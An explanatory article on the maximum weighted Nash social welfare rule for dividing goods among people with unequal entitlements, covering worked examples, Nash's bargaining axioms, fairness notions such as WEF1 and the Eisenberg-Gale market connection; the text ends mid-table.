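# Maximum weighted Nash social welfare as a rule for fair allocation

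## Dividing goods when some people are owed more than others

Fair division is the branch of economics and computer science that studies how to share resources among people who value them differently. Much of the field assumes that everyone has an equal claim, but often they do not. In *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation*, Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues (2019) describe three investors who build a facility together and must divide its use. Alice pays 3/5 of the construction cost, and Bob and Charlie pay 1/5 each. Alice can reasonably expect a share that she values at least three times as highly as Bob's or Charlie's. The same problem arises when a will favours close relatives over distant ones, and when parliamentary seats, which are identical goods, are distributed according to votes.

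One way to divide goods among people with unequal claims is the maximum weighted Nash welfare rule (MWNW). It raises each person's utility to the power of that person's claim, multiplies the results and selects the division with the largest product. The unweighted product goes back to John Nash's work on two-person bargaining. Brown, Laddha and colleagues (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for the Weighted Nash Social Welfare*, trace the weighted form to bargaining theory of the 1970s.

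### Agents, goods and weights

An agent is a person or group that receives goods. Each agent $i$ has a weight $w_i > 0$, which is the size of $i$'s entitlement relative to the others'. The weight may be based on money paid in, closeness of kinship, merit, or the number of people in a group. The sum of the weights is $W$, and the set of goods is $M$. An allocation $A$ assigns each good to an agent. Agent $i$ receives the bundle $A_i$ and gets utility $u_i(A_i)$ from it.

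Valuations are additive when a bundle is worth the sum of the values of the goods in it. This assumption is false for a left shoe and a right shoe, but it makes valuations easier to report. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa et al., 2019) describes Spliddit, a not-for-profit fair-division website where each user only has to divide 1,000 points among the goods. Without additivity, users might have to value every possible bundle, and thirty pieces of furniture make more than a billion bundles.

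A good is divisible if agents can split it in any proportion, so that 40% of the good has 40% of its value. Land is roughly divisible, but a car is not. Time at the investors' facility is divisible if they may take over from one another at any moment, but indivisible if they can only book whole hours.

### The product and what it selects

The weighted Nash welfare of an allocation is

$$\mathrm{WNW}(A) = \prod_i u_i(A_i)^{w_i}.$$

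Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a car, a piano and a painting, and the will gives Ann a claim twice as large as Ben's. Each spreads 12 points over the three goods.

| | Car | Piano | Painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (weight 2) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben (weight 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If Ann takes the car and the piano and Ben takes the painting, their utilities are 10 and 5 and the product is $10^2 \times 5 = 500$. If the piano goes to Ben instead, the product is $6^2 \times 9 = 324$. No other division gives a product above 324, so MWNW selects the first.

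Researchers usually work with the logarithm, $\sum_i w_i \ln u_i(A_i)$, which ranks allocations in the same order. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant does not change that order either. *New Convex Programming Technique for Nash Social Welfare and Scheduling* (Feng, Hu and Li, 2026) makes the weights sum to 1, which turns the product into a weighted geometric mean.

If any agent has zero utility, the whole product is zero, so MWNW gives every agent positive utility whenever some allocation does. When no allocation does, as with three heirs and two goods, every product is zero. In that case, MWNW first maximises the number of agents with positive utility, then the weighted product of those agents' utilities.

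Several groups of agents may tie for the largest size. Chakraborty, Igarashi and their co-authors allow any of them. Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2021), in *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited*, instead choose the group with the highest product, but this choice can depend on the units used to measure value. Suppose Ann has weight 2, Ben has weight 1, and both value a single good at 10. Ann's product is $10^2 = 100$ and Ben's is 10, so Ann gets the good. If the same value is written as 0.1, Ann's product is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and Ben's is 0.1, so Ben gets it.

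### Why not the sum, or the minimum?

Two older objectives are alternatives to the product. The utilitarian objective maximises the sum of utilities, and the egalitarian objective maximises the smallest utility. *A Better-than-e^{1/e} Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare* (Viswanathan, 2026) describes the first as efficient but says it can be unfair to some agents, and the second as fair but says it can be inefficient. The contrast is sharper when claims are unequal. Suppose Ann and Ben, still with weights 2 and 1, inherit six identical bottles of wine, which Ann values at 2 each and Ben at 1 each.

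| Bottles to Ann | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Sum | Minimum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 64 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 108 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 | **128** |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 100 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | **12** | 0 | 0 |

Maximising the sum gives Ann everything. Maximising the minimum gives her two bottles and Ben four, so Ann gets less wine despite her larger claim, because she likes wine more. The weighted product is largest when Ann gets four bottles and Ben gets two, which matches the ratio of their claims.

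If Ben quadruples all his numbers, maximising the sum gives him every bottle, and the egalitarian division switches to four for Ann and two for him. The weighted product still gives Ann four and Ben two, because the change multiplies every entry in its column by the same factor. Caragiannis and his co-authors call this property scale-freeness. One could try to make the other two objectives scale-free by giving each heir a fixed budget of points, as Spliddit does. But then a bottle is worth the same to both heirs, so the sum is the same for all seven divisions, and the minimum is largest at three bottles each, which ignores Ann's larger claim.

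Dividing each utility by the agent's proportional share before taking the minimum accounts for unequal claims, but it handles some cases badly. With one good and two agents, one agent always gets zero, so both possible allocations have the same minimum. Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong point out that breaking the tie by the next-smallest value gives the good to the agent with the smaller claim, because dividing by a smaller share produces a larger number.

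The product can also distinguish between divisions that have the same sum and the same minimum, and this mattered in practice. In January 2016, one of four brothers with more than thirty pieces of furniture to divide wrote to the website Spliddit. He had tried its demonstration with three people and five goods, with everyone placing 200 points on every good, and the site had given three goods to one person and one to each of the others. Its algorithm then guaranteed each person a certain minimum, in this case 200 points, and maximised the sum subject to that guarantee. A division into two, two and one has the same sum and the same minimum, but its product, counted in goods, is 4 instead of 3. Caragiannis and colleagues report that Spliddit has used the product since May 2016.

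The product rule never leaves an agent with zero utility if some allocation gives everyone something, even when this lowers total utility. *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) constructs a family of instances with equal weights, the smallest of which has four agents and four goods. Agent 1 values good 1 at 4. Agent 2 values good 1 at 3 and good 2 at 1, agent 3 values good 2 at 3 and good 3 at 1, and agent 4 values good 3 at 3 and good 4 at 1. All other values are zero. Only one allocation gives everyone something, and its utilities are 4, 1, 1 and 1. Another allocation yields 4, 0, 3 and 4, so agent 2 loses 1 while agents 3 and 4 gain 5 between them. The product rule must still choose the first. This instance makes the word "perfectly" hard to defend in Viswanathan's statement that Nash welfare "perfectly balances fairness and efficiency".

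### Three standards for an allocation

An allocation is Pareto optimal if no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This tests for waste and does not depend on how much each person is owed. Suppose Ann gets the car and the painting, for a utility of 8, and Ben gets the piano, for a utility of 4. If swapping the painting for the piano raises their utilities to 10 and 5, the original allocation was not Pareto optimal.

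Weighted proportionality compares each agent's bundle with the whole estate:

$$u_i(A_i) \ge \frac{w_i}{W}\, u_i(M).$$

Ann is due two thirds of her 12 points, which is 8, and Ben is due 4. An allocation with utilities 10 and 5 gives both at least what they are due. An allocation with utilities 8 and 4 gives them exactly what they are due, but it is wasteful because the first allocation is better for both. Fairness and Pareto optimality therefore need separate checks.

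Weighted envy-freeness compares agents with each other. For every pair $i$ and $j$ it requires

$$\frac{u_i(A_i)}{w_i} \ge \frac{u_i(A_j)}{w_j}.$$

Both sides use agent $i$'s own valuation, but each divides a bundle's value by the weight of the agent who holds it. If the left side is smaller, the difference is $i$'s weighted envy towards $j$. When Ann has the car and the piano, she compares $10/2 = 5$ for her own bundle with $2/1 = 2$ for Ben's painting. Ben compares $5/1 = 5$ for the painting with $7/2 = 3.5$ for Ann's bundle, so neither envies the other.

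With two agents and additive valuations, weighted proportionality and weighted envy-freeness are equivalent. With three or more agents, weighted envy-freeness is stricter. In the investor example, Alice, Bob and Charlie have weights 3, 1 and 1. If Bob values his own hours at 2, Charlie's at 3 and Alice's at 5, he has exactly the fifth of the total value that proportionality requires. But he envies Charlie, who has the same weight and holds hours that Bob values more than his own.

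If the goods are divisible, a weighted envy-free allocation exists for any weights. With a single indivisible good, both standards can fail. Suppose the estate is one house, which Ann and Ben both want. The heir who doesn't get it has utility zero, which is less than any positive share of the house's value and less than that value divided by the other heir's weight. This is true whatever the weights are, since even an heir with a 1% claim is due 1% of the value.

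Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues generated sets of 1,000 random instances with two to five agents and two to nine goods, and checked every possible allocation in each one. Weighted envy-free allocations became more common as the number of goods grew and rarer as the number of agents grew. They were almost always rarer with unequal weights than with equal ones.

### Fairness up to one good

Since indivisible goods rule out an exact guarantee, researchers forgive a shortfall that one good would repair. Weighted envy-freeness up to one good (WEF1) allows agent $i$ to envy $j$ as long as the envy disappears once some good $g$ leaves $j$'s bundle:

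$$\frac{u_i(A_i)}{w_i} \ge \frac{u_i(A_j \setminus \{g\})}{w_j}.$$

The removal is only hypothetical, and $j$ keeps the good. A WEF1 allocation always exists under additive valuations, and *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (Teh, 2026) extends this result to mixtures of goods and chores. The guarantee can be weak, though, because the removed good may be very valuable. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) notes that in the equal-weight version it may be a house or an expensive car. If a house is the entire estate, WEF1 permits giving it to an heir with a 1% claim.

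In other cases WEF1 is very strict. Suppose Ben has weight 1 and Ann has weight 100, and they share 110 goods that Ben values at 1 each. Ben's proportional share is about 1.09 goods. If he gets one good and Ann gets 109, he values his own bundle at $1/1 = 1$ per unit of weight and Ann's at $109/100 = 1.09$. Removing one of Ann's goods only lowers her ratio to 1.08, so the allocation violates WEF1, even though Ben is less than a tenth of a good short of his proportional share.

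The reason is that the removed good is in Ann's bundle, and Ben divides the value of everything in her bundle by her weight. Removing $g$ from $j$'s bundle lowers $i$'s envy by $u_i(g)/w_j$. Adding a copy of $g$ to $i$'s own bundle lowers it by $u_i(g)/w_i$, because $i$ divides the value of that bundle by $i$'s own weight. Removal therefore lowers Ben's envy by 0.01, while a copy lowers it by 1. If Ann also values each good at 1, removal lowers her envy by 1 and a copy lowers it by 0.01.

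These amounts are also the most envy that each version tolerates, so a smaller amount gives an agent more protection. Counting the removed good protects agents with small weights, because it tolerates little envy toward agents with large weights, whereas counting the added good protects agents with large weights. When weights are equal, the two tolerances are the same, so the question does not arise.

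Chakraborty, Igarashi and their co-authors responded with weak weighted envy-freeness up to one good (WWEF1), which accepts either repair. The envy must disappear when a good leaves $j$'s bundle, as in WEF1, or when a copy of it joins $i$'s bundle:

$$\frac{u_i(A_i \cup \{g\})}{w_i} \ge \frac{u_i(A_j)}{w_j}.$$

For additive valuations, this amounts to tolerating envy of up to $u_i(g)/\min\{w_i, w_j\}$, the larger of the two allowances for every pair. Ben's single good now passes because, with a copy added to his bundle, he would compare 2 with 1.09.

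Proportionality has a one-good version too. Weighted proportionality up to one good (WPROP1) requires that each agent who does not already hold everything would reach the proportional share with one more good $g$ from outside the bundle:

$$u_i(A_i \cup \{g\}) \ge \frac{w_i}{W}\, u_i(M).$$

WPROP1 adds one good to an agent's bundle before comparing it with the agent's proportional share, so it favours agents with large weights and can conflict with WEF1. Suksompong's *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Items* gives an instance with ten identical goods and ten agents, nine of weight 1 and one of weight 100. WEF1 requires giving each agent one good, since an agent with nothing would envy anyone with two goods even after one was removed. Under WPROP1, the agent of weight 100 has a proportional share of about 9.17 goods and must receive at least nine. No allocation satisfies both, so no rule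 for indivisible goods can guarantee every reasonable-looking version of weighted fairness at once.

How fair is an allocation that maximises the weighted product, both when people can split the goods and when they cannot? And can anyone find that allocation, or one close to it, in a reasonable time?

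## Why the weights are exponents in a product

The weighted product comes from bargaining theory, which studies how people divide the gains from an agreement. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can make a deal only if both consent. He represented each possible deal as a point whose coordinates are the two people's utilities. Both utilities are zero if they make no deal, so each coordinate is a person's gain. He assumed that the set of points is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Lotteries ensure this, because a coin toss between two deals gives each person the average of their utilities from those deals.

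Nash's own example is a barter between Bill, who owns five things, and Jack, who owns four.

| Good | Owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

The solution is the deal with the largest product of gains. Bill hands over the book, whip, ball and bat, and receives the pen, toy and knife. He gains 20 − 8 = 12 and Jack gains 9 − 4 = 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4 and the product only 56.

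### Nash's conditions

Nash did not start from the product. He started from conditions that a solution should meet and proved that only the product meets them. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, states them as follows:

- Pareto optimality: the two people do not settle on a deal if another is better for both.
- Scale invariance: changing the units of one person's utility does not change the deal.
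- Symmetry: if the set of points looks the same after the two people swap places, they gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the two people still choose it.

The proof starts by choosing units so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No available point can have coordinates that add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric region bounded by the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. In that region, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1) as the solution. Since (1, 1) is also available in the smaller set, independence makes it the solution there too. By scale invariance, the result also holds in the original units.

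Roth showed that Pareto optimality can be replaced with the requirement that both people gain something. Suppose they settled on a wasteful deal. We can scale down the utilities until some better deal has the coordinates that the wasteful one had. If people can always accept less than they could get, the scaled-down set lies inside the original and still contains those coordinates. By independence, the solution must keep its original coordinates, but by scale invariance, they must shrink with the utilities, which is a contradiction.

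### Dropping symmetry

Nash wrote that the symmetry condition expresses "equality of bargaining skill". It is the only condition that requires equal treatment, so it is the one to give up when claims differ.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten arrived at unequal exponents while studying bargainers who lack information about each other, in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972). Each bargainer may be one of several types, and each type's payoff enters the product with its own exponent. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that their derivation adds two axioms to Nash's to handle the types' weights. Kalai returned to bargaining with full information in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) and characterised every solution that satisfies Nash's conditions except symmetry.

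Suppose Ann and Ben bargain over one dollar, which each values at face value. Symmetry would give them half each. Without symmetry, they might agree on another split, such as 2/3 for Ann and 1/3 for Ben, and that split determines the outcome of every other bargain between them. For any other set of deals, we can choose units so that the point where $u_A^{2/3} u_B^{1/3}$ is largest becomes (2/3, 1/3). In these units, no available point has coordinates that add up to more than 1, for the same reason as in Nash's proof. The set therefore fits inside the set of possible deals over the dollar, from which Ann and Ben chose (2/3, 1/3), so by independence they choose the same point here.

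The exponents are thus the shares in which two people would split a sum of money that they value alike. Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, gives the general form for any number of people:

$$\prod_i (u_i - c_i)^{w_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the utility that person $i$ has without an agreement. In the division of an estate $c_i$ is zero, the value of an empty bundle, and the formula becomes weighted Nash welfare. If Bill's weight were twice Jack's, the deal that Nash found would score $12^2 \times 5 = 720$, and the one in which Bill keeps the ball would score $14^2 \times 4 = 784$. Bill would keep the ball.

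### Replacing a weight with copies

Kalai also showed that unequal weights can arise from bargaining among equals. Suppose again that Ann has weight 2 and Ben has weight 1.

1. Replace Ann with two copies of her who have the same preferences. There are now three bargainers, all with weight 1.
2. A deal that would have given Ann a gain of $x$ gives each copy a gain of $x$. Ben's gain is still $y$.
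3. Nash's solution extends to three people, so the three choose the deal with the largest product of gains, $x \times x \times y$.
4. This product equals $x^2 y$, the weighted product for the original Ann and Ben.

For the three investors with weights 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, the corresponding negotiation has three Alices, one Bob and one Charlie. Any fractional weights scale up to whole numbers in this way, and irrational weights are limits of fractional ones.

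*Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) criticises Kalai's notion of a copy as too restrictive for anything but a state-controlled economy, and instead lets a player's copies divide the player's gain as they like. This change makes no difference for the weighted product. If the two Anns divide $x$, the product is largest when each takes $x/2$, and it then equals $x^2 y/4$, which ranks all deals in the same order as $x^2 y$.

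The replication argument also shows that, under the unweighted product, a player can often gain by posing as two independent agents. Fixed entitlements prevent this. If Ann poses as two heirs, the will still gives them a combined weight of 2, so each has weight 1 and the outcome does not change.

### From a bargain to a ranking

Nash's theorem is about the deal two people should expect to reach. In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura used the product as a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how good they are for a group. They measured each person's welfare from an origin, a state among the worst imaginable for everyone, and derived the product of the gains from a set of conditions. One condition is that the ranking must not depend on who is who. Using unequal weights means deliberately giving up this condition.

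MWNW uses the product to rank only the allocations themselves, not lotteries over them, and this matters when goods are indivisible. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weights and each values a car at 2 and a piano at 1. Giving each of them one good yields a product of 2, whoever gets the car. Tossing a coin for the car and giving the loser the piano yields an expected utility of 1.5 each and a product of 2.25, so Nash's solution is the coin toss. Under MWNW, the two allocations that give each person one good tie. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) allows ties by defining the weighted Nash solution as a set of outcomes.

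### Why a multiplier would do nothing

As with Ben's quadrupled numbers for the wine, multiplying one agent's utilities by a constant leaves the ranking of allocations unchanged. A weight placed in front of a utility is itself such a constant:

$$\prod_i w_i u_i = \Big(\prod_i w_i\Big) \prod_i u_i .$$

The first factor on the right is the same for every allocation, so the weights would not affect which allocation is chosen, but they do when used as exponents.

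Multipliers do affect a sum. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) defines an asymmetric version of the relative utilitarian solution, which puts everyone's utilities on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. This rule gives Ann all six bottles of wine, rather than the four she gets when the weights are exponents in a product. On the common scale, a bottle is worth the same to both heirs, but Ann's multiplier is twice Ben's, so each bottle adds more to the total if it goes to her.

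Adding a constant to an agent's utility can change the allocation the rule chooses, although rescaling the utility cannot. Suppose Ben already owns six bottles of the same wine and counts them in his utility. If Ann gets $k$ of the inherited bottles, the weighted product is now $(2k)^2(12 - k)$, which is 512 for four bottles and 864 for six, so Ann would get all six. The rule therefore needs an agreed zero point. In fair division, an agent who receives nothing has zero utility, whatever they already own.

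### The exchange rate between agents

The logarithmic form, $\sum_i w_i \ln u_i(A_i)$, shows how the rule trades one agent's gain against another's loss. A small change $\Delta u_i$ in agent $i$'s utility changes the sum by about

$$w_i \, \frac{\Delta u_i}{u_i}.$$

The fraction is the relative change in $i$'s utility. A 1% gain to an agent of weight 2 has about the same effect as a 2% gain to an agent of weight 1, since the first multiplies the product by $1.01^2 = 1.0201$ and the second by 1.02. For large changes, one has to compare the factors themselves. If an agent of weight 2 loses half her utility, the product falls to a quarter, and an agent of weight 1 would need to quadruple her utility to offset the loss.

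Ann's and Ben's inheritance illustrates the exchange rate. Moving the piano from Ann to Ben lowers her utility from 10 to 6, a factor of 0.6, and raises his from 5 to 9, a factor of 1.8. With equal weights, the product is multiplied by $0.6 \times 1.8 = 1.08$, so Ben should have the piano. With Ann's weight of 2, it is multiplied by $0.6^2 \times 1.8 \approx 0.65$, so she keeps it. The two allocations tie when Ann's weight is about 1.15 times Ben's, so she keeps the piano only if her weight is above that level.

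Engineers arrived at the same objective while studying a different problem, how to share capacity in communication networks. Garg, Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2019), in *Approximating Nash Social Welfare under Submodular Valuations through (Un)Matchings*, trace it to three separate fields: bargaining theory; networking, where it is called proportional fairness; and economics, where it matches the outcome of a market in which everyone has the same budget.

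### Weights as numbers of people

When each agent is a group and $w_i$ is the number of its members, the weighted product over groups can be read as an unweighted product over individuals. Chakraborty and colleagues mention a model in which the groups are the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities of Singapore. If every member of group $i$ gets the value $u_i(A_i)$ from the group's bundle, the product over individuals contains that value once per member, so the group contributes $u_i(A_i)^{w_i}$. If the members instead divide the value equally, the group contributes $(u_i(A_i)/w_i)^{w_i}$, which differs only by a constant factor, so the same allocations maximize the product.

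Chakraborty and colleagues check this reading on identical goods. Suppose the weights are whole numbers, every agent values every good at 1, and there are exactly as many goods as the weights add up to. MWNW then gives each agent $i$ exactly $w_i$ goods, or one good per group member. To see why, start from this allocation and move one good from group $i$ to group $j$. The product changes by the factor

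$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{w_i}\Big)^{w_i} \Big(1 + \frac{1}{w_j}\Big)^{w_j}.$$

The first term is always below $1/e$ and the second is always below $e$, so the product falls. Larger transfers don't raise it either, because each further good adds less to the logarithm for the group that receives it and subtracts more from the logarithm for the group that gives it up. With five one-hour slots for the three investors, the division 3, 1, 1 has a product of 27, and moving one of Alice's hours to Bob lowers it to 16.

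The match depends on the number of goods. In Suksompong's instance with ten goods and ten agents, MWNW gives each agent one good, so the one agent with weight 100 gets far less than its proportional share. The group reading also assumes that one valuation can represent a whole group. If members disagree about the goods, they do not all get $u_i(A_i)$, and the exponent includes members whose valuations the formula leaves out.

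A weight can stand for a probability instead of a head count. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* studies cooperation among agents in different universes who cannot observe one another. It suggests that basing the weight of each type of agent on its probability is reasonable on grounds of fairness, since a more likely type would be expected to occupy more universes. It adds that other fairness criteria could also matter.

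Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, interprets the exponents using the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose for a society without knowing who in it they will be. A utilitarian behind the veil maximises the average of everyone's utility, weighted by the probability of being each person. Garrabrant instead uses the geometric average, which raises each utility to the power of that probability and multiplies the results. The same formula can settle a conflict within one person. In one example, part of a person wants to save the world and has weight 2/3, while another part wants to play video games and has weight 1/3. The person may be in any of five kinds of world, in which an hour of effort is one to five times as effective. The weighted product is largest if the person works full time in the three worlds where effort is most effective and plays in the other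 two. These interpretations give the exponents an intuitive meaning but do not justify using a geometric average. One reason to use it is scale invariance, since an ordinary average depends on the units in which each person's utility is expressed.

### Bargaining power and desert

One objection to these derivations is that *Rational Bargaining* describes the weights as bargaining power, and having more power doesn't make someone more deserving. Nash's bargainers are highly rational and fully know each other's preferences, so a deal between them reflects what each could do without the other. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weights and bargain over \$900, but Ben will receive \$300 if the talks fail and Ann will receive nothing. The product of their gains is largest when Ben gets \$600 and Ann \$300, even though Ben has done nothing to deserve the larger sum.

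Philosophers and economists have also questioned the conditions. David Gauthier, in *Bargaining and Justice* (1985), asks what bargaining theory can contribute to principles of justice, and argues against independence of irrelevant alternatives. The best-known rival to Nash's solution, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, violates that condition. It makes each person's gain proportional to the most that the person could get. Suppose Ann's utility is the fraction of a cake that she eats, while Ben's is twice the fraction that he eats. With equal weights, both solutions halve the cake. Now suppose Ben can enjoy at most half the cake, so that his utility never exceeds 1. This removes only outcomes that neither solution had selected, and Nash's solution still halves the cake, giving Ann a utility of 1/2 and Ben a utility of 1. That division looks fair if one compares amounts of cake, but not if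 one compares satisfaction. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives Ann two thirds of the cake, so that both reach 2/3. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes a similar contrast: Nash's solution tends to react more strongly to one player's advantage, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution treats players who could each reach 1 as deserving equally.

Much of the objection about power does not apply to unequal claims to an estate. Chakraborty and colleagues take the weights from publicly known and accepted measures, such as eligibility or merit, so an heir's skill at haggling does not affect them. An heir's ability to walk away doesn't matter either, because every agent's utility is measured from an empty bundle. The dollar example also gives the weights a meaning unrelated to power. A will that leaves Ann two thirds of a sum of money and Ben one third sets their exponents,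 and the product extends that ratio to goods they value differently.

The bargaining interpretation fits better when the agents are states that have to reach an agreement. Garg and colleagues list water allocation and climate agreements among the applications of the weighted product, as do Feng and colleagues. A state's weight in such talks could represent its population or need, but also its power. The formula is the same in each case, so whoever sets the weights has to defend them on grounds other than the formula.

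Nash's conditions concern consistency between choices. Even if everyone accepts the weights, none of the conditions guarantees an agent a particular share. Whether Ann gets two thirds of the estate by her own valuation depends on whether she and Ben can split the goods.

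## Goods that can be split: exact proportionality and no envy

With divisible goods, fairness alone is easy to achieve. If every agent gets a fraction $w_i/W$ of each good, everyone has exactly the proportional share, and nobody has weighted envy because the bundles differ only in size. *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2021) treats the value of this split as the natural meaning of an entitlement when goods are divisible. However, the split can be wasteful because it ignores differences in how agents value the goods.

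Suppose Ann now has weight 3 and Ben weight 1, and they inherit two fields, X and Y, which they can split anywhere.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (weight 3) | 2 | 1 |
| Ben (weight 1) | 1 | 2 |

The proportional split gives Ann three quarters of each field and Ben a quarter, so their utilities are 2.25 and 0.75. But Ann prefers X and Ben prefers Y. If Ben trades his quarter of X for half of Y, Ann's utility stays at 2.25 and Ben's doubles to 1.5. MWNW selects the resulting division. For divisible goods with additive valuations, the rule always achieves weighted proportionality, weighted envy-freeness and Pareto optimality.

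### The Eisenberg-Gale program

Let $x_{ig}$ be the fraction of good $g$ that agent $i$ receives, and $v_i(g)$ the value that $i$ places on the whole good. MWNW then solves the following problem, which Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale introduced in 1959:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_i w_i \ln u_i\\ \text{subject to}\quad & u_i = \sum_g v_i(g)\,x_{ig} \ \text{ for every agent } i,\\ & \sum_i x_{ig} \le 1 \ \text{ for every good } g, \qquad x_{ig} \ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

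If each agent values at least one good, the proportional split gives everyone positive utility, so the special rule for agents with zero utility is unnecessary.

The problem is a convex program because any mixture of two feasible allocations is feasible and the logarithm is concave. An allocation that no small change can improve is therefore globally optimal. The optimal utilities are unique, but more than one allocation may achieve them. For example, if two fields are identical, agents can swap them without changing anyone's utility.

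To find the condition for an optimum, let $u_i$ be the optimal utilities and $u'_i$ the utilities in any other feasible allocation. Mix the two allocations, with a small proportion $t$ of the second. Agent $i$'s utility becomes $u_i + t(u'_i - u_i)$, and the objective changes by about

$$t \sum_i w_i\, \frac{u'_i - u_i}{u_i}.$$

At an optimum this cannot be positive, so every feasible allocation satisfies

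$$\sum_i w_i\, \frac{u'_i}{u_i} \le W.$$

The converse also holds. Since $\ln z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$, an allocation that meets this condition has

$$\sum_i w_i \ln \frac{u'_i}{u_i} \le \sum_i w_i \Big(\frac{u'_i}{u_i} - 1\Big) \le 0,$$

so no alternative scores higher.

For the two fields, Ann should get all of X before she gets any of Y, because she values X more relative to Y than Ben does. If she also gets a fraction $y$ of Y, the objective is $3\ln(2+y) + \ln(2-2y)$. Its derivative is zero when $3/(2+y) = 1/(1-y)$, which gives $y = 1/4$.

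### Deriving the two guarantees

Weighted proportionality follows by choosing the alternative that gives everything to agent $i$. Every other agent then has zero utility, and the condition becomes

$$w_i\, \frac{u_i(M)}{u_i} \le W, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u_i \ge \frac{w_i}{W}\, u_i(M).$$

For weighted envy-freeness, move a small fraction $t$ of everything in $j$'s bundle to $i$. Agent $i$ gains $t\,u_i(A_j)$ and agent $j$ loses $t\,u_j(A_j)$, which is a fraction $t$ of $j$'s utility. No other agent is affected. Since the objective cannot rise,

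$$w_i\, \frac{t\,u_i(A_j)}{u_i(A_i)} - w_j\, t \le 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{u_i(A_i)}{w_i} \ge \frac{u_i(A_j)}{w_j}.$$

The second inequality contains only $i$'s valuation. Agent $j$'s valuation drops out because losing a fraction $t$ of the bundle reduces $j$'s utility by exactly the same fraction, whatever $j$'s tastes are.

This cancellation depends on the logarithm. Hoefer, Schmalhofer and Varricchio (2022), in *Best of Both Worlds*, prove a version of the slice argument for any rule that maximises a sum $\sum_i f_i(u_i)$ with differentiable functions $f_i$. Taking the slice from $j$ lowers $f_j(u_j)$ by about $t\,u_j f_j'(u_j)$. This amount is the same at every level of utility only if $f_j$ is a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant. With square roots, the loss would grow with $j$'s utility, and the rule would not be scale-free.

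Hoefer and his co-authors prove the result for a cake, a single good whose parts may differ, such as a plot of land with a lake at one end. A slice that is 1% of the land might contain most of what $i$ likes about it and nothing that $j$ likes. The argument still works because an earlier theorem guarantees a slice that is worth the same fraction of the original piece to both agents.

In the example, Ann compares $2.25/3 = 0.75$ for her own bundle with $0.75/1 = 0.75$ for Ben's three quarters of Y, so she is exactly at the point where envy would begin. Ben compares $1.5/1 = 1.5$ for his own bundle with $(1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5$ for Ann's, so he is far from that point. Ann also gets exactly her proportional share, three quarters of her total of 3, while Ben gets twice his share of 0.75.

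### Weights as budgets

A market in which the weights are budgets leads to the same allocation. Each agent $i$ receives $w_i$ in play money, which is worthless outside the market, and each good $g$ has a price $p_g$ that is the same for everyone. The prices and the allocation form a competitive equilibrium if two conditions hold:

- Each agent spends the whole budget, and only on goods with the highest value per unit of money, $v_i(g)/p_g$.
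- The agents together buy exactly the available amount of every good.

Economists call this model a linear Fisher market. *Matching Markets* (2021) gives the classical theorem that the equilibria are exactly the optimal solutions of the Eisenberg-Gale program, and also states that the equilibrium prices are unique.

The prices are the program's multipliers. The multiplier of a good is the rate at which the best achievable value of $\sum_i w_i \ln u_i$ would rise if slightly more of that good were available. A little more of $g$ raises the objective at the rate $w_i v_i(g)/u_i$ if it goes to agent $i$, so $p_g$ is the largest of these rates. Rearranging gives the condition that *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) states for every agent and good:

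$$\frac{v_i(g)}{p_g} \le \frac{u_i}{w_i}, \qquad\text{with equality if } i \text{ receives some of } g.$$

The right side is the utility that agent $i$ gets per unit of budget, so no good gives $i$ more utility per unit of price than the goods that $i$ buys. By the equality, $i$'s portion of $g$ costs $p_g x_{ig} = w_i v_i(g) x_{ig}/u_i$, and summing over all goods shows that $i$ spends $w_i$ in total.

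The prices of the two fields are 8/3 for X and 4/3 for Y, which add up to the total budget of 4. The agents get the following value per unit of money:

| | X (price 8/3) | Y (price 4/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.75 | 0.75 |
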